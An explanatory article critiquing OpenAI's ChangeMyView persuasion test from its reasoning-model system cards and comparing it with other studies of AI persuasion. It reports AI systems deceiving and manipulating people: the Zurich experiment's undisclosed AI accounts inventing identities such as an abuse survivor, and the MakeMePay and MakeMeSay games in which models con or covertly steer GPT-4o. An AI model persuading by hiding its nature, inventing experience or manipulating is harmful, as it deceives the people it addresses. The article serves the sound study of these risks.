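# OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and the persuasiveness of its reasoning models

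## What OpenAI tested and what it reported

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the ChangeMyView test to measure how persuasive its language models are. The test uses posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. OpenAI had its models write replies to these posts, asked people to grade them alongside replies by forum users, and compared the grades. It published results for four releases between September 2024 and February 2025. In the last three, it placed its models in the 80–90th percentile of humans.

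OpenAI published the results in system cards, which report a developer's safety tests of a model at its release. OpenAI (2024) first described the test in the *OpenAI o1 System Card* of 12 September, which covered o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI (2024) issued a second card of the same name on 5 December for the full o1 model. OpenAI (2025) reported the test for o3-mini on 31 January, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) followed on 25 February, for a web research tool that runs on an early version of the o3 model. The cards covered persuasion because the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities, then listed it as a risk category, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk Medium in all four cards.

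All of these releases are reasoning models or run on one. A reasoning model is a language model trained with rewards for good results to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. During training, it gets better at trying different approaches to a problem and catching its own mistakes.

### The forum and the five steps

r/ChangeMyView has about four million members. The user who opens a discussion, known as the original poster, states a view and gives reasons for it. OpenAI's example in every card is a post arguing that visitors should take their shoes off by default: it is polite, shoes carry dirt and germs, and a host feels uncomfortable having to ask. Other users then write replies that argue the opposite. If a reply succeeds, the original poster awards it a "delta", a mark which records that their view has changed. This is much of what makes the forum useful for studying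 persuasion, since the verdict on an argument comes from the person whose opinion was at stake.

OpenAI gave the same five steps in each card:

1. It collected existing posts from r/ChangeMyView.
2. It collected existing "persuasive human responses" as the human baseline, the set of replies with which it would compare the models' replies.
3. It prompted the models to write replies that would persuade the original poster.
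4. It showed human raters a post with either a human argument or a model's argument, and asked them to grade the persuasiveness of the reply from 1 to 5 with a custom rubric.
5. It collected 3,000 of these evaluations and compared the scores of the human and the model replies.

OpenAI calls the result of this comparison the persuasiveness percentile, which is the probability that a random model reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply. A model whose replies were rated about the same as the human replies would score around 50%.

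Nobody on the forum took part in the test. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a forum moderator as saying that OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's data and did not experiment on people who had not consented. So no original poster answered a model's argument, and no model reply could earn a delta. The raters stood in for the original posters and graded a written argument without the back-and-forth that the forum allows.

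### What OpenAI left out

The five steps are most of what OpenAI published about its method, and they are not enough for anyone else to repeat the test.

The largest gap in OpenAI's reporting concerns the raters. OpenAI did not state how many there were, where it found them, what it told them about who had written the replies, or whether they held the view that a reply argued against. In the same September card, it did report the number of evaluators (44), their field and the number of comparisons they made (5,575) for a comparison of model and expert answers on biology.

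OpenAI also did not publish the rubric. A grade of 4 could mean that the rater found the argument well built, thought it would change the original poster's mind, or felt their own opinion shift, and an argument can do one of these without doing the others. The word "persuasive" in step two is also ambiguous in the cards. OpenAI may have used only replies that had won a delta, which would make the baseline a strong one, or it may have included replies that were merely trying to persuade.

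OpenAI did not report how many posts it used, how it chose them or what mix of topics they covered, so readers cannot tell whether the test was mostly about household etiquette or about abortion and gun control. It also did not report the instructions it gave the models. The same model would probably score quite differently if asked for a short, casual comment than if asked for the most convincing argument possible.

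OpenAI did not report how long the human or model replies in the ChangeMyView test were, though length could have affected the ratings. People whom OpenAI hired to probe o1-preview for weaknesses noted that in some domains it was more convincing than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, because its answers were more detailed. If raters reward detail, a model could beat forum users partly by writing more than they do. OpenAI formatted the expert answers in its biology comparison to control for differences of style, but it mentioned no such step for the ChangeMyView test.

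OpenAI also gave no error margins for the percentiles in its text, and it did not explain how it divided the 3,000 evaluations among the models or how it counted ties, which must be common on a five-point scale. If OpenAI split the evaluations evenly between the six model versions in the September results and the human baseline, each group had about 430, and a score near 80% would have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. The true margin would be wider if the same raters or posts appeared many times, and narrower if OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings for each model. In either case, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

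OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit that lets it train models on the site's content, as Retraction Watch noted, so the models may have seen some of the test's posts during training, along with the replies that won deltas. In the February card, OpenAI reported this kind of contamination in some of its biology tests and marked others as clean, but it did not say whether the ChangeMyView test was contaminated. The concern is greater for deep research, which can search the web and could in principle find the original thread. OpenAI switched browsing off for the two persuasion games in that card, but its description of the ChangeMyView test does not specify the setting.

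None of this shows that the scores are wrong. It does mean that a reader has to take them largely on OpenAI's word.

### The scores

Of the four cards, only the September one includes a figure for every model version. "Pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" refer to a model before and after OpenAI applies its safety measures for release. The pre-mitigation versions are research models, trained to be helpful even when a request is unsafe.

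| Model | Reasoning model? | Version | Persuasiveness percentile, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | Not specified | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | Not specified | 78.1% |
| o1-mini | Yes | Pre-mitigation | 68.4% |
| o1-mini | Yes | Post-mitigation | 69.5% |
| o1-preview | Yes | Pre-mitigation | 75.7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | Post-mitigation | 81.8% |

OpenAI summarized the results for GPT-4o and the two reasoning models as about 70–80%, which slightly overstates o1-mini's result and slightly understates that of the released o1-preview. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the comparison, matched the human baseline.

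Oddly, o1-preview scored six points higher in the table after safety training than before it, and OpenAI did not explain why. The two versions went through different final training, which might have changed how they write, and some of the gap may be noise. Refusals cannot explain it, since a model that declined to argue would presumably get worse grades, and OpenAI later wrote that its model does not refuse this task.

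For the three later releases, OpenAI's text gives a range instead of individual scores. In December, OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini all at roughly 80–90%. It gave the same range in January for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1, and in February for "all models including deep research". Each time, it added that it had not seen models perform far better than humans, which it associated with scores above the 95th percentile. Models that appear in both the September and December cards scored higher in December. For example, o1-mini had been just under 70% in September.

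OpenAI sometimes tested near-final versions of its models rather than the ones it released. The September scores for o1-preview came from a near-final version, and the December card replaced them with results for the released one. In the web edition of the December card, OpenAI (2024) specified that it had also run the Preparedness Framework tests of o1 on a near-final version. It used a near-final version of o3-mini for the human-rated persuasion tests too. OpenAI described the later changes as small training improvements on the same base model and judged that the earlier results still held. That seems reasonable for most purposes, though scores can shift by several points between a near-final version and the released one, as the table shows for o1-preview.

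### Reasoning and the comparison with GPT-4o

The scores in the reasoning models' cards do not support the claim that reasoning training makes models more persuasive. OpenAI placed GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in the same range as the reasoning models in September, December and January.

In the September figures, GPT-4o scored 78.1%, between the two versions of o1-preview and nearly nine points above the better version of o1-mini. Of the four reasoning versions in the table, only the released o1-preview beat it, by 3.7 points, which is not much given the likely margins of error. The big jump in the table, about 28 points, is from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model.

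This does not show that reasoning has no effect on persuasiveness either. The models differ in more than the one respect. OpenAI describes o1-mini as a faster model that is particularly good at coding, for instance, so its low score may have nothing to do with how it reasons. To isolate an effect, OpenAI would have had to compare versions of one model that differed only in their reasoning, and it reported no such comparison. (Its label for the capability behind the test, "argumentative reasoning", refers to the skill of building a rebuttal and not to this method of training.)

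### The other persuasion tests

OpenAI also ran a test with human raters called Persuasion Parallel Generation. Each rater saw two short political messages, written by different models from the same prompt and in support of the same side, and picked the more persuasive one as if reading both on social media. The prompts covered several styles of persuasion, including sarcasm, disparagement, logical argument and writing meant to go viral. Each model's score is its win rate against GPT-4o, where 50% means the two models are equally persuasive. The test includes no human writing, so it doesn't show how any of the models compares with people.

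The gaps with GPT-4o were small. In September, o1-mini won 48.3% of its comparisons before mitigation and 46.8% after, while o1-preview won 48.8% and 53.9%. OpenAI called the last figure a modest increase, not a new tier of capability. It also said the ordering closely matched that of the ChangeMyView test, with the released o1-preview first, then GPT-4o, then the pre-mitigation o1-preview, and took this as a sign that both tests were robust. The tests do agree on those three, which is somewhat reassuring given how little is known about the ChangeMyView raters. But o1-mini trailed GPT-4o by nine or ten points on the forum posts and was almost level with it on political messages.

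In December, pre-mitigation o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons, and GPT-4o came out ahead of every reasoning model in the test. OpenAI left out the post-mitigation o1 because its safety training made it refuse to write political persuasion. In January, OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o with 53.3%, while both versions of o3-mini lost to GPT-4o. The six-point rise does not necessarily mean that o1 had improved, because OpenAI compared each new release with the latest GPT-4o in use at the time. It noted in December that the current GPT-4o took more user preference data into account than the one it had tested in September. The win rates show GPT-4o and the o1 models close to parity, with neither consistently ahead, which fits the ChangeMyView scores. The February card has no political-message test, and OpenAI wrote there that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion.

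The remaining two tests are games in which the target is another model, GPT-4o, rather than a person. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist who tries to talk GPT-4o into handing over money after it has supposedly received $100. Pre-mitigation o3-mini obtained a payment in 79% of conversations. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without noticing the ploy. Pre-mitigation o3-mini succeeded 73% of the time.

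## What the percentile means

OpenAI's persuasiveness percentile is P(M > H), the probability that the rating of a random model reply, M, is higher than the rating of a random human reply, H. Statisticians call this the probability of superiority, or the common-language effect size. To calculate it, they pair every model reply with every human reply and find the share of pairs in which the model reply has the higher rating.

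A model reply's percentile is the share of human replies it beats. P(M > H) is the average of these percentiles over all the model's replies, so a score of 80% means that the model's replies beat 80% of human replies on average. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2024, it called the percentile a rough interpretation of the score.

The score depends only on which rating in each pair is higher, so it doesn't measure how persuasive either reply is. A model would score 100% if its replies all got a 2 and the human replies all got a 1, even though the raters thought little of any of them. It would also score 100% if its replies all got a 5 and the human replies a 4. Average ratings would tell these cases apart, but OpenAI did not publish them. (Whether a high rating goes with a changed mind is a separate question.)

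### Replies and people

The percentile ranks a model's replies among human replies. This differs from ranking the model among people, because people write many replies of varying quality, and some write far more than others. Ars Technica's headline, *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, presents it as a ranking of people. OpenAI's own wording makes the mistake easy, since it placed its models in a percentile "of humans".

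Because the percentile counts replies rather than users, a model could score 75% whether it outperformed every user but one or lost to every user but one. The first would happen if one very persuasive user wrote a quarter of the human replies, and the model lost to those but beat all the others. The second would happen if one unpersuasive user wrote three quarters of the replies, and the model beat only those.

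Some of the forum's users are unusually good at changing minds. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* compared the users at the top of its all-time ranking for deltas with equally active users who persuaded people less often. The top persuaders were more likely to cite outside evidence, reason in moral terms, and echo some of the original post's content. They also wrote longer comments, used less informal language, and went back and forth more with other users. These correlations don't establish which habits win people over, but because the two groups were equally active, the top persuaders didn't earn more deltas simply by posting more.

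A typical reply probably has fewer of these features, and a language model can easily supply several of them on request, such as length and a formal register. That might be enough to beat most forum replies without matching the best persuaders, who also respond to what the other person says. OpenAI's test could not measure this last skill in people or models, because its raters graded single written replies.

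OpenAI concluded that its models do not outperform top human writers. This may well be right, but OpenAI inferred it from a score against the whole human baseline and did not report a comparison with top writers' replies.

### How large a gap the score implies

A simple model helps to show what a given score would mean. As an illustration, suppose that the ratings of human and model replies both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread. The score then depends only on d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

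P(M > H) = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 appears because both replies in each comparison are random. The median model reply beats a share Φ(d) of the human replies.

| Score | Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Human replies that the median model reply beats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.74 | 77% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 88% |
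| 90% | 1.81 | 96.5% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 99% |

When a model scores 80%, its median reply is at about the 88th percentile of human replies. The median is higher than the score because the score is an average, and a few poor replies pull that average down a lot. A reply can be only about 12 points above the median but as many as 88 points below it.

The gap between the averages in the table also grows unevenly with the percentile. It almost doubles from 80% to 95%, the mark that OpenAI associates with superhuman persuasion. Even within OpenAI's stated range of 80–90%, it grows from 1.19 standard deviations to 1.81.

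On these assumptions, a model with a score of 80% could still be much less persuasive than the best human writers. A person whose replies were all at the 95th percentile of the human baseline would beat a random reply from that model about two thirds of the time. But the same score is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's summary that its models' arguments are "similarly persuasive" to human-written ones. The model's average reply would be 1.19 standard deviations above the average human reply, and social scientists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large.

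Real ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot follow a smooth bell curve, so these figures are only a guide. They also don't account for ties.

### Ties

On a five-point scale, many pairs of replies will have the same rating. The following shares are invented to illustrate how much this can matter:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
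| Model replies | 0% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The average rating is 3.0 for human replies and 3.7 for model replies. If we draw one reply from each row at random, the model's is rated higher 56% of the time, the human's is rated higher 20% of the time, and the two tie 24% of the time.

The score is therefore 56% if ties count as losses for the model, 68% if each side gets half of them, and 80% if they count as wins. OpenAI did not say in any of the four cards which rule it used. Read literally, its definition requires the model's reply to have the higher rating, so every tie would be a loss. Statisticians usually split ties, which has the advantage that two equally good groups score 50%.

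A score of 50% means parity only if each tie counts as half a win. If a model's replies got exactly the same spread of ratings as the human replies in the table, the model would score 37% with ties counted as losses and 63% with ties counted as wins. OpenAI reported 50.2% for GPT-3.5 in September. If OpenAI split the ties, GPT-3.5 matched the human baseline, but if it counted them as losses, GPT-3.5 probably did better than the baseline.

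The rule for ties would matter less if OpenAI had several people rate each reply and averaged their grades, since exact ties would then be rarer, but it did not report whether it did this. It also did not say how it counted ties, which makes the scores harder to interpret than they look.

### Which human replies the models had to beat

OpenAI described the human baseline in two ways. In its list of steps, it said it collected "persuasive human responses". In its definition of the score, it said it compared the model with "a randomly selected human response". Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI first selected persuasive replies and then drew from them at random.

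OpenAI did something similar in the biology comparison in the same September card, where it explained that it drew each expert answer at random from the three that had scored highest in an earlier test. It did not explain whether a reply in the ChangeMyView test had to have won a delta to count as persuasive.

If the baseline contains only delta-winning replies, a score of 80% is impressive, because the model's replies would usually be rated higher than arguments that had each changed somebody's mind. Its percentile among all replies on the forum would probably be higher still, so calling the result a percentile of humans would understate it. If the baseline is an ordinary sample of replies, the same score is much less impressive, because the sample also includes hasty comments and weak arguments.

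Suppose, for illustration, that delta-winning replies get ratings half a standard deviation higher than ordinary ones. Under the bell-curve model, a score of 80% against delta winners would then correspond to about 88% against ordinary replies, and a score of 80% against ordinary replies would correspond to about 69% against delta winners. The real difference could be smaller, since a delta reflects one original poster's judgment and OpenAI's raters may have had different tastes.

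GPT-3.5's September score is weak evidence that the baseline was not very strong, since it would be somewhat surprising if such an old model had matched arguments that had all changed minds. The evidence is weak because raters might give good grades to fluent, orderly writing whether or not it would have persuaded the original poster.

OpenAI also did not specify whether it compared replies to the same post. Some opinions are much easier to argue against than others, so mixing posts within pairs would add noise, which tends to pull the score toward 50%. If the model and human replies cover different sets of posts, one side could have had easier opinions to argue against. OpenAI avoided this problem in its test of political messages by pairing only messages from the same prompt.

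### Why the scores changed between cards

OpenAI's stated range rose from 70–80% in September to 80–90% in the later cards. OpenAI applied the higher range to older models too, so the rise doesn't by itself show that its models became noticeably more persuasive over the autumn.

Most of the change in the range is due to o1-mini, which had scored just under 70%, more than ten points below the later range. The near-final version of o1-preview that OpenAI tested in September had already scored 81.8% after safety training, which is inside the later range, and GPT-4o was only two points below it.

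In December, OpenAI attributed any slight differences from the earlier card to a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview. Neither change applies to o1-mini. The test compared each model's replies with human replies, so a newer GPT-4o should not have affected any other model's score.

One possibility is that OpenAI had updated o1-mini. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January, uses comparison figures from the latest versions of live models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. If OpenAI did the same in December, a newer o1-mini might have scored higher, but the December note does not mention an update.

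The change looks stranger in the figures Ars Technica reported, which put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. These figures do not match the September chart, so they presumably come from a later one. The chart in OpenAI's web edition of the December card includes GPT-3.5, though the text gives no values. If the reported figures are right, o1-mini was still slightly below the range OpenAI stated for it in December; GPT-3.5 had dropped by 12 points, and the gap between the two models had grown from about 19 points to 39.

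An easier human baseline or a more generous rule for ties would have raised both models' scores, so neither change alone can explain why one score rose while the other fell. The changes in score are also too large to be due to chance if each model had a few hundred ratings.

Something must have spread the models further apart. More consistent ratings could have contributed, because disagreement among raters makes real differences between replies harder to detect. In the bell-curve model, if half of the variation in ratings came from the raters, averaging it out would raise a score of 80% to 88% with the same replies. Combined with a tougher human baseline, this would fit the reported pattern. Different posts, new instructions to the models or updated models could also fit it. Of these changes, OpenAI reported only the new versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview for the ChangeMyView test.

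So scores from different system cards can't safely be compared. Comparisons within a card are sounder, provided that OpenAI treated all the models in it alike. The later range of 80–90% stayed the same across three cards, which is mildly reassuring, but a score could move within that range by as much as most of the differences between models in September.

The problems with ties, the human baseline and o1-mini's rise follow from OpenAI's own cards and some arithmetic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised another problem with the December card in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He objected that OpenAI had run its dangerous-capability tests on a weaker version of o1 than the one it released. He asked OpenAI which results reflected the released model and got no substantive answer in the two days before he published. He also argued that such tests give a lower bound on what a model can do,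 whereas a decision about safety needs an upper bound. His criticism is a fair objection to relying on o1's score, but it doesn't explain why o1-mini's score went up.

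## Rated persuasiveness and changed minds

OpenAI's raters graded arguments written to persuade someone else. Their grades measure how persuasive a reply looked, not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind. Persuasion studies also use two outcomes that are closer to measuring changed minds. One is whether the person who held the view awarded a delta, and the other is attitude change, the shift in people's own opinions compared with a control group. An argument can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

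A reply to OpenAI's example post about shoes might give five well-organized reasons for letting guests keep their shoes on and get a 5 from a rater. If the original poster had already considered all five, it won't change their mind. Another reply might point out in two sentences that a guest with a bad hip may be unable to bend down and may hate having to explain why. A rater might give it a 2 because it covers only one exception, but it could easily win a delta from a poster who had never thought of that exception.

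The delta could reflect only a small change. Original posters can award one for modifying a view as well as for giving it up, so this poster might still want shoes off in nearly every case. On a scale from 0 to 100, their agreement with their original view might fall from 90 to 85. A different reply could lower it from 90 to 75 and earn no delta, because they still hold the view.

Deltas also have no control group for comparison. Some original posters would have softened their views anyway after writing out their reasons and reading dozens of replies. Experiments on attitude change account for this by asking the same questions of people who saw no persuasive message. But an average result doesn't show how many people moved. An average shift of six points could mean that everyone moved by six, or that one person in ten moved by sixty and the rest didn't move.

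### How well ratings predict persuasion

People who design health campaigns often choose between messages by asking an audience how persuasive each one seems. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages to see whether this works. The message people rated as more persuasive was also more effective in 58% of the comparisons, which was not significantly different from chance.

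Other researchers are more positive about ratings. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that ratings are useful for planning campaigns.

Both findings can be true, because a correlation across people does not show which message works better. Suppose three people rate message A at 5, 4 and 3, and their attitudes shift by 8, 6 and 4 points. Three others rate message B at 4, 3 and 2, and their attitudes shift by 9, 7 and 5 points. Across all six people, ratings and shifts have a correlation of about 0.66, but B shifts attitudes more on average even though A has the higher average rating.

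OpenAI's test compares messages, so O'Keefe's result is more relevant. If his 58% applied to each pair of replies, a model whose replies were rated higher in 80% of pairs would actually be more persuasive in only about 55%. That estimate is probably too low. Ratings should be a better guide when two messages differ a lot, and errors about single messages tend to cancel out over hundreds of replies. They don't cancel out if raters consistently favor something that does little to change minds, such as polish, which language models are very good at.

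### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to measuring whether AI changes people's minds by posting AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView itself. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they commented on 1,061 posts through accounts that did not disclose the use of AI. They described the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), and asked the forum's moderators to keep their names private.

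The researchers first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalized:** the models also received the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments.
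- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on delta-winning comments wrote the replies.

The generic and personalized replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. A member of the team reviewed all the comments for harmful content.

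The researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among active users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

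The human baseline covers direct replies to posts. For the percentiles, the researchers ranked users by the share of their comments that won a delta. They included users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year counted as experts.

Personal data made little visible difference, since the generic replies did almost as well. The community-aligned replies won deltas about half as often as the others, so training on past winning replies seems to have hurt.

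### Consent and false identities

The forum's users did not know about the experiment and had not consented to it. The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and they apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study.

Some of the accounts also claimed false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a domestic violence shelter worker, and someone writing "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that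 it had damaged the forum because users can no longer trust that they are talking to people.

After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, Retraction Watch reported in April 2025. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. It replied that it had no authority to do so, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit announced formal legal demands against the researchers. Soon afterwards, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

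### Whether the comparison with forum users was fair

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply but could not do the same for human commenters, so the comparison with people is observational. It favored the humans in some respects, since the researchers credited a human comment with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. They also reported that the AI's advantage remained after they accounted for how quickly each comment was posted.

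The missing posts are a bigger concern because they make up more than half of the total. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, excluding those posts would inflate the AI's success rate. This probably can't explain the whole gap between the AI and humans. Even if the 583 missing posts were spread evenly across the conditions and none had produced a delta, the generic replies would have succeeded about 7.6% of the time and the community-aligned ones about 4%. Both rates are above the human baseline of 2.7%, though that baseline might also change if it included deleted posts.

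The system also had advantages over an honest forum user. It could write 16 drafts and post the best one, which is a legitimate strength of AI but means that the results reflect the whole system rather than a model's typical reply. It could also invent personal experience, such as having worked with abuse victims. Such claims can persuade people regardless of the argument around them, and the researchers did not separate the replies that made them from the rest.

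The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can win far more deltas than ordinary forum comments when it hides that it is an AI and sometimes lies about its identity. It is weaker evidence about the quality of AI arguments.

The result supports OpenAI's finding that models can outperform typical replies on the forum, but the two percentiles measure different things. The Zurich percentile ranks the system's average success rate among users, while OpenAI's is the chance that one reply beats another. If we apply OpenAI's formula to the deltas and split ties evenly, the generic replies score only 57%, even though they are at the 98.7th percentile of active users. The score is low because 81% of pairs are ties, in which both replies earned a delta or neither did. We can't use either number to confirm or refute a score of 80–90% based on ratings.

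### GPT-4 in live debates

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured participants' opinions directly and with their consent. They recruited 900 people in the United States and had each debate either another participant or GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

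Each pair debated one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned the sides, and each ten-minute debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The reference group debated a human who had no personal data about them, so the study compares GPT-4 with human opponents, not with having no debate.

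GPT-4 with personal data did best, with 81% higher odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Without personal data, GPT-4's estimated advantage was 22%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with personal data than without it.

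Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 with personal data was also more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. They withdrew this claim in an *Author Correction* in September 2026, after finding that they had calculated the comparison with the wrong reference category. The corrected comparison has a P value of 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The correction doesn't change the finding that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human opponents.

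These opponents were not especially hard to beat, since they were paid participants arguing under time limits, often for a side they had not chosen. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move further toward the side they were arguing. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, since its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage and participants recognized it as an AI about three quarters of the time.

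Salvi and colleagues translated their main result into a 64.4% chance that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, excluding ties. The same conversion gives about 55% for GPT-4 without personal data, which is the closer match to OpenAI's test. Both figures are above 50%, but lower than OpenAI's score of 78.1% for GPT-4o in September 2024. The models and tasks differ, so the lower figures don't prove that OpenAI's raters exaggerated the gap, but they do suggest that a model can have a modest effect on opinions even when raters would score its arguments much higher.

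### Single messages and conversations

OpenAI tested single written replies, but people mostly use these models in conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this difference matters. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

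In two conditions, participants instead read a 200-word message. A message from GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5, a later and larger model, shifted them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models shifted attitudes by 2.94 and 3.60 points more than the messages did. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after a GPT-4o conversation, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

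The single messages are the closest match to OpenAI's test, and they changed minds to some extent, which is evidence that model-written arguments do more than get high ratings. Conversation had an extra effect, so OpenAI's test probably understates how far a model could shift someone's opinion in practice. The test may not understate how the model ranks among humans, because people may also be more persuasive when they can respond to objections.

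The experiments also help to explain what makes a model persuasive:

- **Facts:** telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, compared with simply telling them to be persuasive. The next-best technique beat the simple instruction by only 1.37 points, and some, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than it.
- **Training after the initial stage:** the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison.
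- **Size:** ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- **Personal data:** information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one.

OpenAI's raters may have rewarded replies for being longer and more detailed. If the extra length consisted of evidence, they may have rewarded something that does change minds. But when told to focus on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Raters who don't check the claims would miss the false ones.

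The gap between the two GPT-4o versions also suggests that OpenAI's comparisons with the latest GPT-4o can depend a good deal on which version was the latest at the time.

The effects in points cannot be converted into OpenAI's percentile, since these experiments did not include human persuaders. Even a comparison with the control group would give a low percentage. If people's final attitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 6.1 points means that a random reader of GPT-4o's message would agree more than a random member of the control group only 57% of the time. Because people's attitudes depend mostly on what they thought beforehand, whereas raters' grades depend mostly on the reply, a message that clearly works can still score far below 80% on attitudes.

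The results also may not carry over well to ordinary life. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues noted that people may not choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

### The average across studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that directly compared language models with people. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and produced 12 estimates, two of them from the debates by Salvi and colleagues. On average, the models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero and not statistically significant.

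Under the bell-curve model, a gap of 0.02 corresponds to a score of 50.6%, while OpenAI's 80% corresponds to a gap of 1.19. Part of this difference arises because most of the 12 estimates measure people's own opinions or intentions, while OpenAI's score is based on grades of persuasiveness. Two of the 12 use ratings of how effective a message seemed, so the average doesn't measure only changed minds.

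The results behind the average also vary a lot. Hölbling and colleagues attributed about three quarters of that variation to real differences rather than chance, and the choice of model, the topic and the use of conversation together accounted for most of it. With only 12 estimates, though, it's hard to tell which of these factors mattered. Five of the estimates are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 also only matched the human baseline in OpenAI's September test. None of the studies tested o1, o3-mini or deep research.

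An earlier and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and also found AI about as persuasive as people overall. It covered many kinds of AI communicator, including virtual assistants and robot journalists, so its result is weaker evidence about language models.

The meta-analyses don't contradict OpenAI's figure, but they give little reason to expect that a model rated more persuasive than most forum replies will be equally far ahead at changing minds. However, they mostly cover older systems, and some models can have a clear advantage in some settings even if the average advantage is near zero, as personalized GPT-4 did in the debates.

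## Superhuman persuasion and the Medium rating

A persuasion rating above Medium would have stopped OpenAI from releasing o1 until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if it rated every risk Medium or below after mitigation, and to continue developing a model only if it rated every risk High or below.

The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. It covers persuasion as well as biological weapons, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the risk from persuasion seriously. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, he had recently predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

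### The four levels

OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make inexpensive to produce. It reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of effort. A model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

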